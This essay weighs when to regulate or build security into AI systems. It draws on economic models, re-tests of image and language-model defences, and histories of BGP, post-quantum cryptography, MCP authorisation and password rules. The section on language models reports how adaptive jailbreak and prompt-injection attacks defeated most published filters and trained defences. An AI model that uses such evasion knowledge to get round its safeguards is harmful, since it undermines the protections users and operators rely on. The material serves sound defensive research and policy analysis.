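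If nobody could withdraw the system, the second year would also lose 2 on average, and the trial would be a mistake. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, even an optimistic planner should hold back somewhat, while a mildly pessimistic one may still want limited use to learn from it. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* argues on practical grounds for small experiments that expose harms while people can still limit them.

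Attacks on AI involve both kinds of learning. Testers can measure in a laboratory whether an attack works, but not how many criminals will try it or which targets they will choose. Gans similarly argues that people's responses to a technology may change once it is widely used. So research can more easily improve an insurer's estimate of whether a defence works than its estimate of whether the insurer will need one.

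### Rules for a regulator who knows less than the developer

A regulator may also have to rely on a developer that knows more and has reasons to be optimistic. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study this situation in *Robust Technology Regulation*. In their model, the developer learns privately about a technology's dangers while developing it, and neither side can undo the progress. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or even whether there is anything to learn, so it chooses the rule with the best worst-case result.

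That rule combines a fixed fee for starting with a hard limit on how far development may go. The developer pays nothing extra for further steps below the limit, so if it stops early, it must have learned something discouraging, and a more cautious regulator would want it to stop too. A charge on every step could make the developer stop to save money when the work was still worth doing.

The hard limit deals with what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the company and society would each gain 1 from each further step if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, the company would lose 1 and society would lose 3. The company will continue as long as the chance of danger is below 50%, but society would want it to stop above 25%. At 40%, the company could be sincerely optimistic and still take a risk that society would refuse.

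A tax that rises steadily with development doesn't reliably prevent this. In the worst case, each step without a disaster makes the developer just confident enough to take the next, and society's losses may be unbounded. This danger is realistic where harm comes as a rare catastrophe, because the record looks good until then. The hard limit also stops a developer that has excellent reasons to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept this drawback because the regulator can't tell that developer from one that is only just confident enough to go on.

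If the regulator also learns, it should move the limit as its beliefs change. This supports the small-steps view, particularly the proposal to hire government experts before deciding what to regulate. But a limit that only a legislature could move would lose much of this advantage, and the regulator would still need a reasonable idea of where to set the limit.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the argument to developers that learn both from use and from the passage of time. The best rule in the worst case is then an adjustable cap on how much the technology can grow in each period. Going slowly makes it possible to stop at a lower level if bad news arrives, and it can give researchers time to develop protections.

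The value of that time depends on how much the research achieves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. A rule can cap the risk or fix the completion date, but the other then remains uncertain. A year's delay would be worth little to the insurer if its researchers ended the year no closer to recognising altered photographs.

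Hindsight is a weak test of a precaution, because a precaution can be justified and still turn out to be unnecessary. In the insurer's third case, someone who put $p$ at 20% would be right to act, but would still expect to remove the safeguard unused four times out of five. Koh and Sanguanmoo relied on hindsight in June 2026 when they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems seemed premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by continuing.

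### Four questions about the evidence

The economic models show how the quantities combine, but their sizes have to come from evidence about actual defences, laws and attacks.

The value of $p$ depends on whether early defences hold against new attacks. A defence that stops every attack its designers tried may still have a low $p$ if attackers can study it and change their methods.

The value of $r$ depends on whether security costs more when engineers add it later. If building the defence after an attack cost 10, the same as building it now, the first break-even would rise from 64% to 78%. If it cost 100, the break-even would fall to 39%.

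For $u$, the question is how hard it is to undo an early rule. The answer has to include what companies have already spent to comply, the political effort of repeal, and any protection people lose during the change.

$L$ depends on whether a warning comes before serious harm. If an attack that causes a loss of 20 usually comes first and persuades people to build the defence, someone who waits risks losing 20. They risk losing 500 if the first attack anyone notices is the one that causes a loss of that size.

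## Do early defences hold against new attacks?

In the 2010s, researchers who defended image classifiers specified exactly which attacks they expected, and other researchers later tested the defences. Most failed, though a few kinds have done much better. These results are the best available guide to how large $p$ is likely to be for an early defence.

### The small-change rule

A computer usually stores the brightness of each colour in a pixel as a number from 0 to 255. Under the threat model that most of these researchers used, the attacker receives an ordinary picture and may change every number in it, but none by more than a small fixed amount. A common limit was 8. A pixel with brightness 120 could then become anything from 112 to 128, and a person would see no difference in the picture. If $x$ is the original and $x'$ the altered version, the rule is

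$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le 8$$

The static in the mole example fit a rule of this kind. The rule made defences easy to compare, because researchers only had to count how many altered pictures each classifier still labelled correctly. It also set a sensible minimum standard, since a classifier that fails on changes this small will also fail against an attacker with more freedom.

But the limit is a poor measure of what people notice. Suppose a photograph has a sharp edge between a dark mole, with brightness 40, and pale skin, with brightness 200. Nobody would notice if the whole picture were shifted sideways by one pixel, yet some pixels along that edge would change by 160, twenty times the limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) mentions one-pixel shifts as a subtle change that the limit excludes.

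Their main criticism was that real attackers have little reason to follow the rule, which they counted in well over fifty recent papers. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer creates an advertisement from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. Many papers cited the risk that faint marks on stop signs might confuse self-driving cars, but a vandal could knock the sign over, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

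Gilmer and colleagues accept that an invisible change can help an attacker escape detection for longer. But for someone like the dermatologist, adding invisible static is only one of several ways to cheat.

They also point out that defenders have a large advantage if attackers have to commit to a method first. Early defenders never have that advantage, and defenders who wait have it only until the attackers change their methods again.

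### Re-tests of image defences

Most early defences failed even against attackers who limited themselves to small changes to the input. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces this pattern back to work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images and found that adaptive attacks could evade all of them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine disrupted the calculation that attackers use to find static like that in the mole example. Images that could fool the classifier still existed, but the original tests had shown high accuracy because the standard search no longer found them. With better searches, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely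 and one partly. Four of the seven, when used alone, left the classifier with 0% accuracy under attack.

The other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks until it classifies them correctly. The best-known version calculates new attacks throughout training, and chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta;\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

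The inner part finds the permitted change $\delta$ that most damages the model's answer on picture $x$ with label $y$. The outer part adjusts the model to reduce the average damage. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a model trained this way still labelled 47% of pictures correctly under attack at the limit of 8. Several of the other defences scored between 0% and 9% on the same collection at the same limit, so adversarial training gave real protection.

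However, Athalye and colleagues note that a model adversarially trained under one definition of a small change gets only limited protection when the attacker uses another. They add that earlier researchers had struggled to apply the method to larger collections of pictures. Eight years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still describes adversarial training as hard to scale up and specific to its threat model. It also reports a persistent trade-off between resistance to attacks and accuracy on ordinary pictures.

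Even a small loss of accuracy can outweigh the protection when attacks are rare. An insurer might receive 10,000 photographs a month, four of them altered. If adversarial training lowered its classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs by one percentage point, the classifier would make about 100 more mistakes a month and stop at most four attacks.

The undefended network that Athalye and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 labelled 95% of unaltered pictures correctly. The gap between that and the defence's 47% shows how far the defence was from solving the problem. It doesn't show how much the defence reduced accuracy, because only the 47% was measured under attack.

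Researchers responded to these failures by testing their defences harder. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen recent defences and got around every one. Most of the defences gave no more protection than an ordinary model. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the new attacks worked.

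The designers had often tested their defences with attacks built to beat older ones, without adapting the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences by using existing technical tools more carefully. They had picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, before knowing the results, so the failures were not confined to one type of design. They add that some of the ideas may still have merit if stronger tests support them.

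These re-tests leave out defences that come with mathematical proofs, two of which Athalye and colleagues excluded. A proof can rule out every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has thought of, but a proof for changes of up to 8 gives no assurance about a sticker. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no existing defence comes with proofs, scales, and gives practical protection against the range of attacks that systems in use may face.

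### Why language models are harder to defend

Text has no equivalent of the limit of 8. An attacker can write anything, at any length, and can try again when a model refuses. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this has made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

A wrong label on an image was easy to recognise, but a "harmful" answer has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge, and that model may make mistakes or be open to attack itself. Computers could also calculate changes to an image that were close to the worst case, which made adversarial training possible. With text, human experts still find better attacks than automatic methods do, so developers mostly train models on known attacks. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher may be unable to repeat an earlier test.

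Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the work looks harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, which is roughly what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for. Another is that each generation of models is harder to attack than the last. Rando and colleagues accept this may be true of typical attacks, but think protection against the worst ones has barely improved.

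Later that year, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In the re-test, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none of the twelve proved robust.

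Some of the defences add instructions that remind the model what the user asked for. Against two of these, a fixed set of old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Training on known attacks did no better. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the old attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

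Separate filters, which scan text for signs of an attack, also did badly. Adaptive attacks beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Other defences relied on a check that was meant to be secret from the attacker. Attacks on one of these, MELON, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

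Nasr and colleagues tested whether defences could be beaten, not how much computing power that would take, so they gave their attackers plenty of it. Their results therefore apply to determined attackers, and they still consider filters useful against careless or unskilled ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the participants collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%. A company that tests a defence only with automated attacks may therefore overestimate how well it works.

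In the four re-tests from 2017 to 2025, researchers at least partly defeated 42 of 44 defences. Each team chose which defences to examine, so the result isn't an estimate of how often defences fail in general. Carlini took part in all four re-tests, so the evidence comes largely from one circle of researchers.

Newer work by other teams has found similar results. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for agents that use websites by looking at screenshots. It covered 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only the screenshot and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average in both groups. One reason is that a screenshot doesn't show where a button leads, so a defence that examines only the screenshot lacks the information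 it needs.

The most capable models do better, at least until the attacker makes many queries. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, but only 66% at the largest number of queries tested. Testers could honestly report either figure for the same model, depending on how persistent they assumed the attacker to be.

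### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Most of the defences that failed depend on a model recognising an attack or ignoring it. Engineers can instead assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and use ordinary software to restrict what happens next.

It isn't always obvious which approach a defence takes. *StruQ* (2024) borrows an idea from databases. Programmers once mixed commands and data in a single string, which let attackers slip commands in among the data. Database designers solved this by giving commands and data separate channels. StruQ gives a language model two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. But the database enforces the separation with fixed code, while StruQ relies on training the model to maintain it. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, they succeeded in every case they tried.

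CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), comes closer to the database solution. Two of its designers, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had spent years breaking other people's defences. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system writes its plan for using tools in a restricted form of Python. Software outside the model labels each piece of data with its origin and checks every use of a tool against a policy just before it happens. For example, a policy might forbid the agent to send a confidential file to an address that came from a web page. The rule would apply however persuasive the page was, because the software checks only where the address came from.

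In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models, using simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking. They first used a fixed attack, then an automatic attacker that was told only whether each attempt had worked. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model. Without any defence, the adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time.

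| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard had looked perfect against the fixed attack. DRIFT, which restricts the agent to actions that follow from the user's request, held up much better, although it relies partly on a language model's judgement. Progent, which also limits actions, kept the adaptive attacks' success rate to 7.7%. These attackers had only six rounds to improve each attack, so an attacker with more rounds would probably succeed more often. Nasr and colleagues reached a 71% success rate against PIGuard with a stronger attacker and a different set-up.

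Ma and colleagues also measured usefulness, meaning the share of ordinary tasks an agent completed when nobody was attacking it. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced it by a quarter to a half on every model, because the filters removed harmless text that the agent needed. DRIFT reduced it by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and about 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 70.2% to 45.6%). CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE, a design that tracks where data comes from, each reduced it by at most 7 points. Four of the six people who wrote *AutoDojo* had helped to design ROPE, so the ROPE result needs an independent check.

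Much of the conflict between protection and usefulness comes from vague requests. Some requests specify the action completely, such as changing an address to one the user provides. Others, such as doing everything on a to-do list at some web address, let whoever can edit the page choose the agent's actions. Adaptive attacks on agents protected by PIGuard succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the open-ended ones. Against agents protected by DRIFT, Progent or ROPE, they succeeded in at most 11% of tasks of any type.

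DRIFT and Progent manage this partly by allowing only tools that read information when the request doesn't say what to do. An agent under that restriction can't be tricked into making a payment, but it also can't pay the electricity bill on the to-do list. People often want agents so they don't have to spell out every step, so some of the lost usefulness may be hard to recover.

Designers of newer systems report even stronger protection. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes a design that let no attack through, however many attempts the attacker made. The experiment used ideal policies, which correctly stated what each task required. In practice, a person or another model would have to write those policies, and a policy that was too permissive would let attacks through. Ma and colleagues say that the protection from CaMeL and ROPE also depends on correct policies.

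*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tests both kinds of protection in one system. Its designers proved that outside text could never authorise an action, and adaptive attackers failed in all twelve attempts to make it do so. The system also tried to stop hidden instructions from influencing the model's answers. The designers could only measure how well this worked, and the share of attacks resisted fell from 94% with fixed attacks to 87% with adaptive ones. The designers ran these tests themselves, and such tests have often proved too optimistic, but a proof about which actions are possible deserves more confidence than a success rate.

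### What the record means for timing

These failures are a good reason for lawmakers not to require a particular filter or training method. If a regulator in 2018 had made developers use one of the seven defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, the developers would have gained almost no protection. A rule requiring resistance to small pixel changes would have lasted a little longer, because adversarial training provides some resistance, but it would not have covered stickers or prompt injection.

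A weak test can distort the decision in the insurer's model. The easily removed safeguard had a break-even probability of 33%, assuming it always stopped the expected attack. PIGuard's perfect score against the fixed attack would seem to support that assumption. Under adaptive attack, however, PIGuard stopped only about 47% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If the insurer's safeguard were only that effective, its break-even probability would rise to about 60%.

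DRIFT stopped about 88% of attacks, which would give a break-even of 37%. But if losing the tasks the agent could no longer do cost the company another 10, as much as the safeguard itself, the break-even would return to about 56%. A company that mostly gives its agent precise instructions would lose less and have a stronger case for acting early.

Waiting has not produced a reliable filter. Researchers studied defences for image models for most of a decade without finding a general solution. When they turned to language models, many went back to testing defences on fixed lists of old attacks, which Nasr and colleagues consider worse than the state of image research ten years earlier. A company that waits for a dependable detector before adding any protection could wait a very long time. It can already withhold the payment tool from an agent that doesn't need to make payments.

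Researchers learned how to test defences mainly because people had built some for others to break. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turned some of that experience into guidelines, which ask researchers to begin with why they are testing. If they are worried about a real attacker, the harm and the likely method depend on how the system is used. An insurer that followed this advice would start with what the dermatologist could do instead of a limit on pixel changes.

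Lawmakers could require such tests early without mandating a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers full details of the defence they are trying to beat. Lawmakers would also have to specify how many attempts the attackers get, since the results for Gemini 4 Argon differed by 21 percentage points depending on the number of attempts. Regulators could raise that number as attacks became cheaper, and developers would remain free to replace a defence that failed.

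## Does security cost more when it is added later?

In the insurer's model, a defence costs three times as much to build after an attack as before one. Many engineers would call that ratio far too low. According to a popular rule in software development, a planning mistake can cost a hundred times more to fix late in a project. If the late defence cost 1,000 instead of 30, the insurer's first break-even would fall from 64% to about 6%, and the insurer should defend against almost any plausible attack.

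### The hundredfold rule

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the rule to the American software engineer Barry Boehm, who described the effect in 1976 and expanded on it in a 1981 book. His best-known curve drew on large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. The reasoning is that changing one sentence in the requirements after programmers have finished may mean rewriting hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual.

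The evidence for the rule is weaker than its reputation suggests. The original studies did not publish their data points, and Boehm's curve for small projects was flatter. Menzies and colleagues found that nearly every later citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. One paper listed nine sources for the effect. Only Boehm's book used real project data, and four of the others used fictitious examples.

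They then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time and the stages at which they introduced and removed each fault. A typical fault in the requirements took 13 minutes to deal with at the first review, 10 minutes during tests of individual pieces of code, and 24 minutes during tests of the whole system. For design faults, the time rose from 11 minutes to 13. Only one comparison showed a statistically clear increase, from 8 minutes to 24 for faults introduced during planning.

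These results make it hard to treat the hundredfold rule as a general law, but they provide little evidence about adding security to a system that people already use. Menzies and colleagues had no data from after delivery. Most of the projects were small, with a median team of six, and all used a development method designed to catch problems early. That method came from the institute that employed two of the four researchers. For large projects, engineers at Toshiba and IBM had earlier reported ratios of more than 100 to 1 between fixing faults after delivery and fixing them early, though nobody can now check their figures.

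Menzies and colleagues also accept that the effect may hold for a system's basic architecture. They give the example of an aircraft carrier, where a bad early decision may be too expensive to change even though engineers can easily revise the software for its radar displays. Similarly, a protocol that thousands of organisations use to communicate is likely to be more expensive to change than a filter that one company runs on its own servers.

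### What the internet's networks took on trust

The tens of thousands of networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses each can reach. Three engineers sketched it on napkins over lunch in January 1989. One of them, Yakov Rekhter, recalls in the foreword to O'Reilly's *Practical BGP* that they had two working versions in less than a month.

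Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce their blocks of addresses to neighbouring networks, which pass the announcements on. Murphy (2006), in *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis*, points out that BGP has no way to check whether a network is entitled to announce a block. A network that announces someone else's addresses, deliberately or by mistake, can cut those addresses off or read their traffic. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan, but its false announcement spread abroad and made the site unreachable for much of the world for about two hours.

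BGP had an early safeguard, but its threat model was too narrow. *A Border Gateway Protocol (BGP)* (Lougheed and Rekhter, 1989) left room in the opening message for data that would authenticate a neighbour. That could help against a stranger posing as the neighbour, but not against a false claim from the genuine neighbour. Murphy notes that a later method of authenticating connections has the same gap.

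Engineers later added Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), and published its main design as a standard in 2012. The holder of an address block publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce it. Other networks compare incoming announcements with these records and reject any that conflict. If a block has no record, they can accept the announcement as before, so networks can join one at a time. RPKI keeps the records outside BGP, so nobody had to replace the protocol.

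Adoption took more than a decade longer. Madory (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, reported that on 1 May 2024, for the first time, a majority of routes in the older address format, IPv4, had records. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* puts the share for both address formats together at 67% in late July 2026, citing figures from the network operator Hurricane Electric.

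A published record protects an address block only if other networks check it. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) reports that coverage in Indonesia rose from 66% to more than 90% in three months, but only about 22% of the country's networks were rejecting false routes. Large networks matter most because they carry announcements for many others. Kentik, a network-monitoring company, found in *China Rolls out the ROAs* (July 2026) that enough large networks now check records to keep most conflicting routes from spreading beyond a third of the internet.

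The records also identify only the network where a route should begin, so an attacker can announce a false path to that network and still pass the check. Engineers have designed another kind of record to catch false paths, but the retrofit is still incomplete more than 37 years after the lunch. Ipregistry reports that only about 2.5% of networks had published one of these newer records by July 2026.

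### Could the designers have included the fix?

Cryptographers had invented digital signatures in the 1970s, so the mathematics was available in 1989. At the time, a central office in the United States assigned internet addresses and could in principle have signed a list of who held each one.

But BGP's designers were building for a much smaller network. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, writes in *Happy Birthday BGP* (The ISP Column, 2019) that the protocol was meant for about 500 networks and 10,000 address blocks. By 1994 engineers had changed the way BGP describes those blocks, because the old format was using up addresses too quickly. Anyone who had specified signed records in 1989 would have had to redesign them within five years. Checking signatures would also have strained the routers of the time.

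The mid-1990s might have been a better time to add the records, because the new address format was in place and there were only about 1,000 networks to persuade, compared with 65,000 by 2019. Murphy's *BGP Security Analysis* (1999) already proposed several security solutions. The designers may therefore have been right to leave the records out in 1989, though their successors may have waited too long to add them.

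Huston attributes BGP's survival partly to a feature, unrelated to security, that lets one network upgrade before another. When two networks connect, they exchange lists of the optional features they support. When network numbers were running out, operators could therefore move to longer ones gradually, without agreeing on a switch date. This kind of flexibility makes many later changes easier, including ones the designers didn't foresee.

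Many networks that haven't joined RPKI could now do so with little technical work. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) estimated that operators could cover 47% of the remaining IPv4 blocks with minimal technical effort, and that just ten organisations could raise global coverage by 7%. China's coverage rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, after its national registry began publishing records for the big telecommunications companies.

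The harder problem is that much of the benefit goes to someone else. A network that publishes a record relies on others to check it, and a network that checks records is often protecting other people's addresses. In *Part III* (2008) of *The Future of the Internet*, Zittrain describes this kind of collective action problem as a major barrier to fixing the internet. The internet's modular design makes this worse, because no group that understands the problem sees it as its own responsibility. Operators also take some risk by joining. Kentik reports that a mistake in North Korea's records knocked the whole country offline.

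### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

Cryptographers have tried to start earlier on defences against quantum computers. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a machine large enough, but a spy can copy encrypted messages now and read them once one exists.

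The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the timing problem in a simple inequality. Suppose data must stay secret for $x$ years, replacing the encryption will take $y$ years, and the machine will arrive in $z$ years. Some secrets will be exposed if

$$x + y > z$$

If a hospital must protect records for 20 years and needs 10 years to change its systems, it has to start at least 30 years before the machine arrives, rather than wait for the first successful attack.

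In 2016 NIST, the US standards institute, invited cryptographers to submit replacements. It accepted 69 candidates for the first round, published them for anyone to attack, and narrowed the field in stages. In July 2022 it chose four algorithms to standardise and kept four others for a further round, including SIKE, which had survived almost five years of public scrutiny.

Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two researchers in Belgium, had broken SIKE. They recovered the secret key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Their method relied on a theorem from 1997, which had been available throughout the competition. A government that had made SIKE compulsory in 2021 would have locked companies into an algorithm that an ordinary computer could break.

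Engineers could limit that danger by combining a new algorithm with a conventional one, as Google and Cloudflare did when they tested SIKE on real web connections in 2019. An attacker would have had to break both to read the traffic, so the discovery in 2022 did not make it readable with ordinary computers. Browsers and websites also agree on an algorithm at the start of each connection, so engineers can replace one without redesigning the rest of the system. This flexibility is only safe if they eventually remove old algorithms, because an attacker may trick both sides into using a weak one, as happened with deliberately weakened export encryption.

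NIST published its first three finished standards in August 2024. Under its draft transition plan from that November, it would discourage the most common strengths of the old algorithms after 2030 and disallow the vulnerable ones altogether after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to identify by 2028 which systems they need to change, move the most important ones by 2031 and finish by 2035.

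In 2024 the White House estimated that moving to quantum-resistant cryptography would cost US civilian agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. Nobody knows what an emergency replacement would cost, so the estimate can't show that acting early is cheaper. Cryptographers have known since 1994 what the quantum attack would look like, an advantage that defenders of AI systems usually lack, but they still found it difficult to pick a safe replacement.

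### Authorisation for AI tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives AI applications a common way to connect to tools such as databases, calendars and file stores. The company that offers a tool runs a server, which the AI application connects to. The first version of the specification left out authorisation, so developers who needed to control access over the internet had to devise their own method.

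A revision in March 2025 added a standard method of controlling access based on OAuth, which many websites already used. OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program instead receives a token, a string of characters that works like a temporary key. Developers who had invented their own access controls now had to support the standard method for their servers to work with applications that relied on it.

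In the March design, the tool's server issued tokens, although it could pass the login to another service. This was awkward for companies that already had a central login system. After a further revision in June 2025, the server only had to check tokens and tell applications where to get them. Applications had to state which server each token was for, and servers had to reject tokens meant for other servers. Otherwise, a malicious server could take a user's token and try it on another service.

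Companies that had followed the March version closely therefore had to change their software again three months later. This extra work came from standardising early, but it was modest compared with the decades that BGP's retrofit has taken. The designers could reuse a mature defence, and relatively few companies had built on the protocol. Applications and servers also agree on a version when they connect, so they don't have to upgrade on the same day.

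The first release of the protocol could probably have included authorisation, since OAuth was already more than a decade old. Leaving it out let the designers publish sooner and learn how companies wanted to use the protocol. Authorisation is optional even in the later versions, so some servers may still not require it. Programs running on the user's own computer generally get their credentials another way.

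OAuth also leaves prompt injection unsolved. A token shows that a user has given an application access to a calendar, but not whether a hidden instruction caused the model to delete tomorrow's meetings. BGP's designers left a similar gap by providing for checks on a neighbour's identity but not on the routes it announced. The first MCP specification recommended that a person be able to refuse each use of a tool, which helps if the person reads the request. Nobody could have added a reliable detector for hidden instructions in 2024, because researchers hadn't invented one.

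### Paying to invent and paying to install

Waiting can make a defence cheaper to invent while making it more expensive to install everywhere. Suppose a company can develop a defence for its mole classifier today for $2 million and build it into each new clinic's system for $1,000. If it waits five years, other people's research will cut the development cost to $500,000, but fitting the defence to a system already in use will cost $10,000 per clinic. With $n$ clinics, acting early is cheaper when

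$$2{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000n < 500{,}000 + 10{,}000n$$

Adding security later costs the company more once there are more than about 167 clinics. With 20 clinics, it would save about $1.3 million by waiting. With 2,000, waiting would cost it an extra $16.5 million, before counting any losses from attacks.

Installation costs are likely to be high in health care because, as Finlayson and colleagues warned, medical IT is hard to update. Even if a researcher published an excellent defence for free, most hospitals might remain exposed for years.

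The company could lower that cost before it knows which defence it will need by building in a way to update the classifier remotely at every clinic. If this cut the later installation cost to $1,500 per clinic, waiting would cost $3.5 million for 2,000 clinics, compared with $4 million for acting early. The update system would add its own cost and need protection, since an attacker who controlled it could alter every classifier at once. But it would be useful against static, stickers or an attack nobody has thought of yet.

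## How hard is it to undo an early rule?

A company with a good update system can replace a defence in days, but it can't repeal a rule that requires one. In the insurer's model, a high cost of removal nearly doubled the break-even probability. Older security rules suggest that much of this cost isn't technical. A website can drop a bad password rule by deleting a few lines of code, yet many sites kept theirs for years after experts changed their advice.

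### A capital letter and a symbol

In 2003 Bill Burr, who worked at NIST, wrote an appendix on how hard passwords are to guess. NIST published it in June 2004 as part of its *Electronic Authentication Guideline*. The appendix's threat model was an attacker who knows only a user's name and types guesses into the login page.

The appendix measures a password's strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses. It gives an eight-character password 18 bits if users may choose anything, 24 if the system rejects common words, and 30 if it also requires capitals and symbols. Requiring capitals and symbols was supposed to add 6 bits, which would multiply the number of guesses by $2^6 = 64$.

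Burr had little evidence for that figure. NIST admitted in the appendix that it lacked data on the passwords people choose under different rules, partly because system administrators were reluctant to share them. It relied instead on a 1951 study of how predictable English text is, and warned readers to treat the results as a very rough rule of thumb. It also predicted that people would put the capital first and the symbol last, or write "$" for "s". "Pa$sword1" meets the rule, but an attacker who knows these habits would soon try it.

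The guideline also allowed agencies to do without the capitals-and-symbols rule. Under its stricter target, an attacker could have at most a 1 in 16,384 chance of guessing a password during the password's lifetime. A system with the rule could allow $2^{30}/2^{14} = 65{,}536$ wrong guesses, and one without it 1,024. If the system without the rule locked an account for a day after every six wrong guesses, an attacker would need about 170 days to make 1,024. An agency could therefore have skipped the rule and required a new password every five months, or locked accounts for longer.

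Reilly (2017), in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*, attributes the advice to change passwords every 90 days to Burr's document. However, users in the appendix's examples change them every two years or every ten years, so organisations that demanded a new password each quarter were following a stricter rule than the text.

By 2017 researchers had far more data, much of it from stolen password files. Consumer Reports' *Man who suggested complicated always changing passwords now has regrets* explains that complicated requirements annoy people, who then choose weaker passwords or reuse old ones. Burr said he had been "barking up the wrong tree". NIST rewrote its advice that year. According to the security company Enzoic, NIST first said that organisations "should not" require mixtures of characters, then changed this to "shall not" in the next revision.

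That revision is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which also forbids routine password changes unless there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. It requires new passwords to be checked against a list of common or stolen ones, and to have at least 15 characters when they are the only protection. The revision took almost four years, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments (NIST, 2025), even though it needed no vote in Congress.

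Websites were even slower to change. *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan, 2022) examined 120 of the most popular sites five years after NIST changed its advice. It found that 45% still required particular kinds of characters, while 75% let users choose the most common passwords, such as "abc123456". Many had kept the character requirement, which did little good, without adding a more useful check for common passwords.

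On the wider web, by contrast, the most common password policies made few demands. In *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, Alroomi and Li (2023) worked out the rules of 20,119 sites in December 2021, using software that tried to open accounts with carefully chosen passwords. Most sites followed outdated guidelines, but the most popular policy, on 8.3% of sites, accepted any password, even one character long. Alroomi and Li suspect that the default settings of web software explain some of these weak policies. If so, a few software makers could correct thousands of sites by changing a default.

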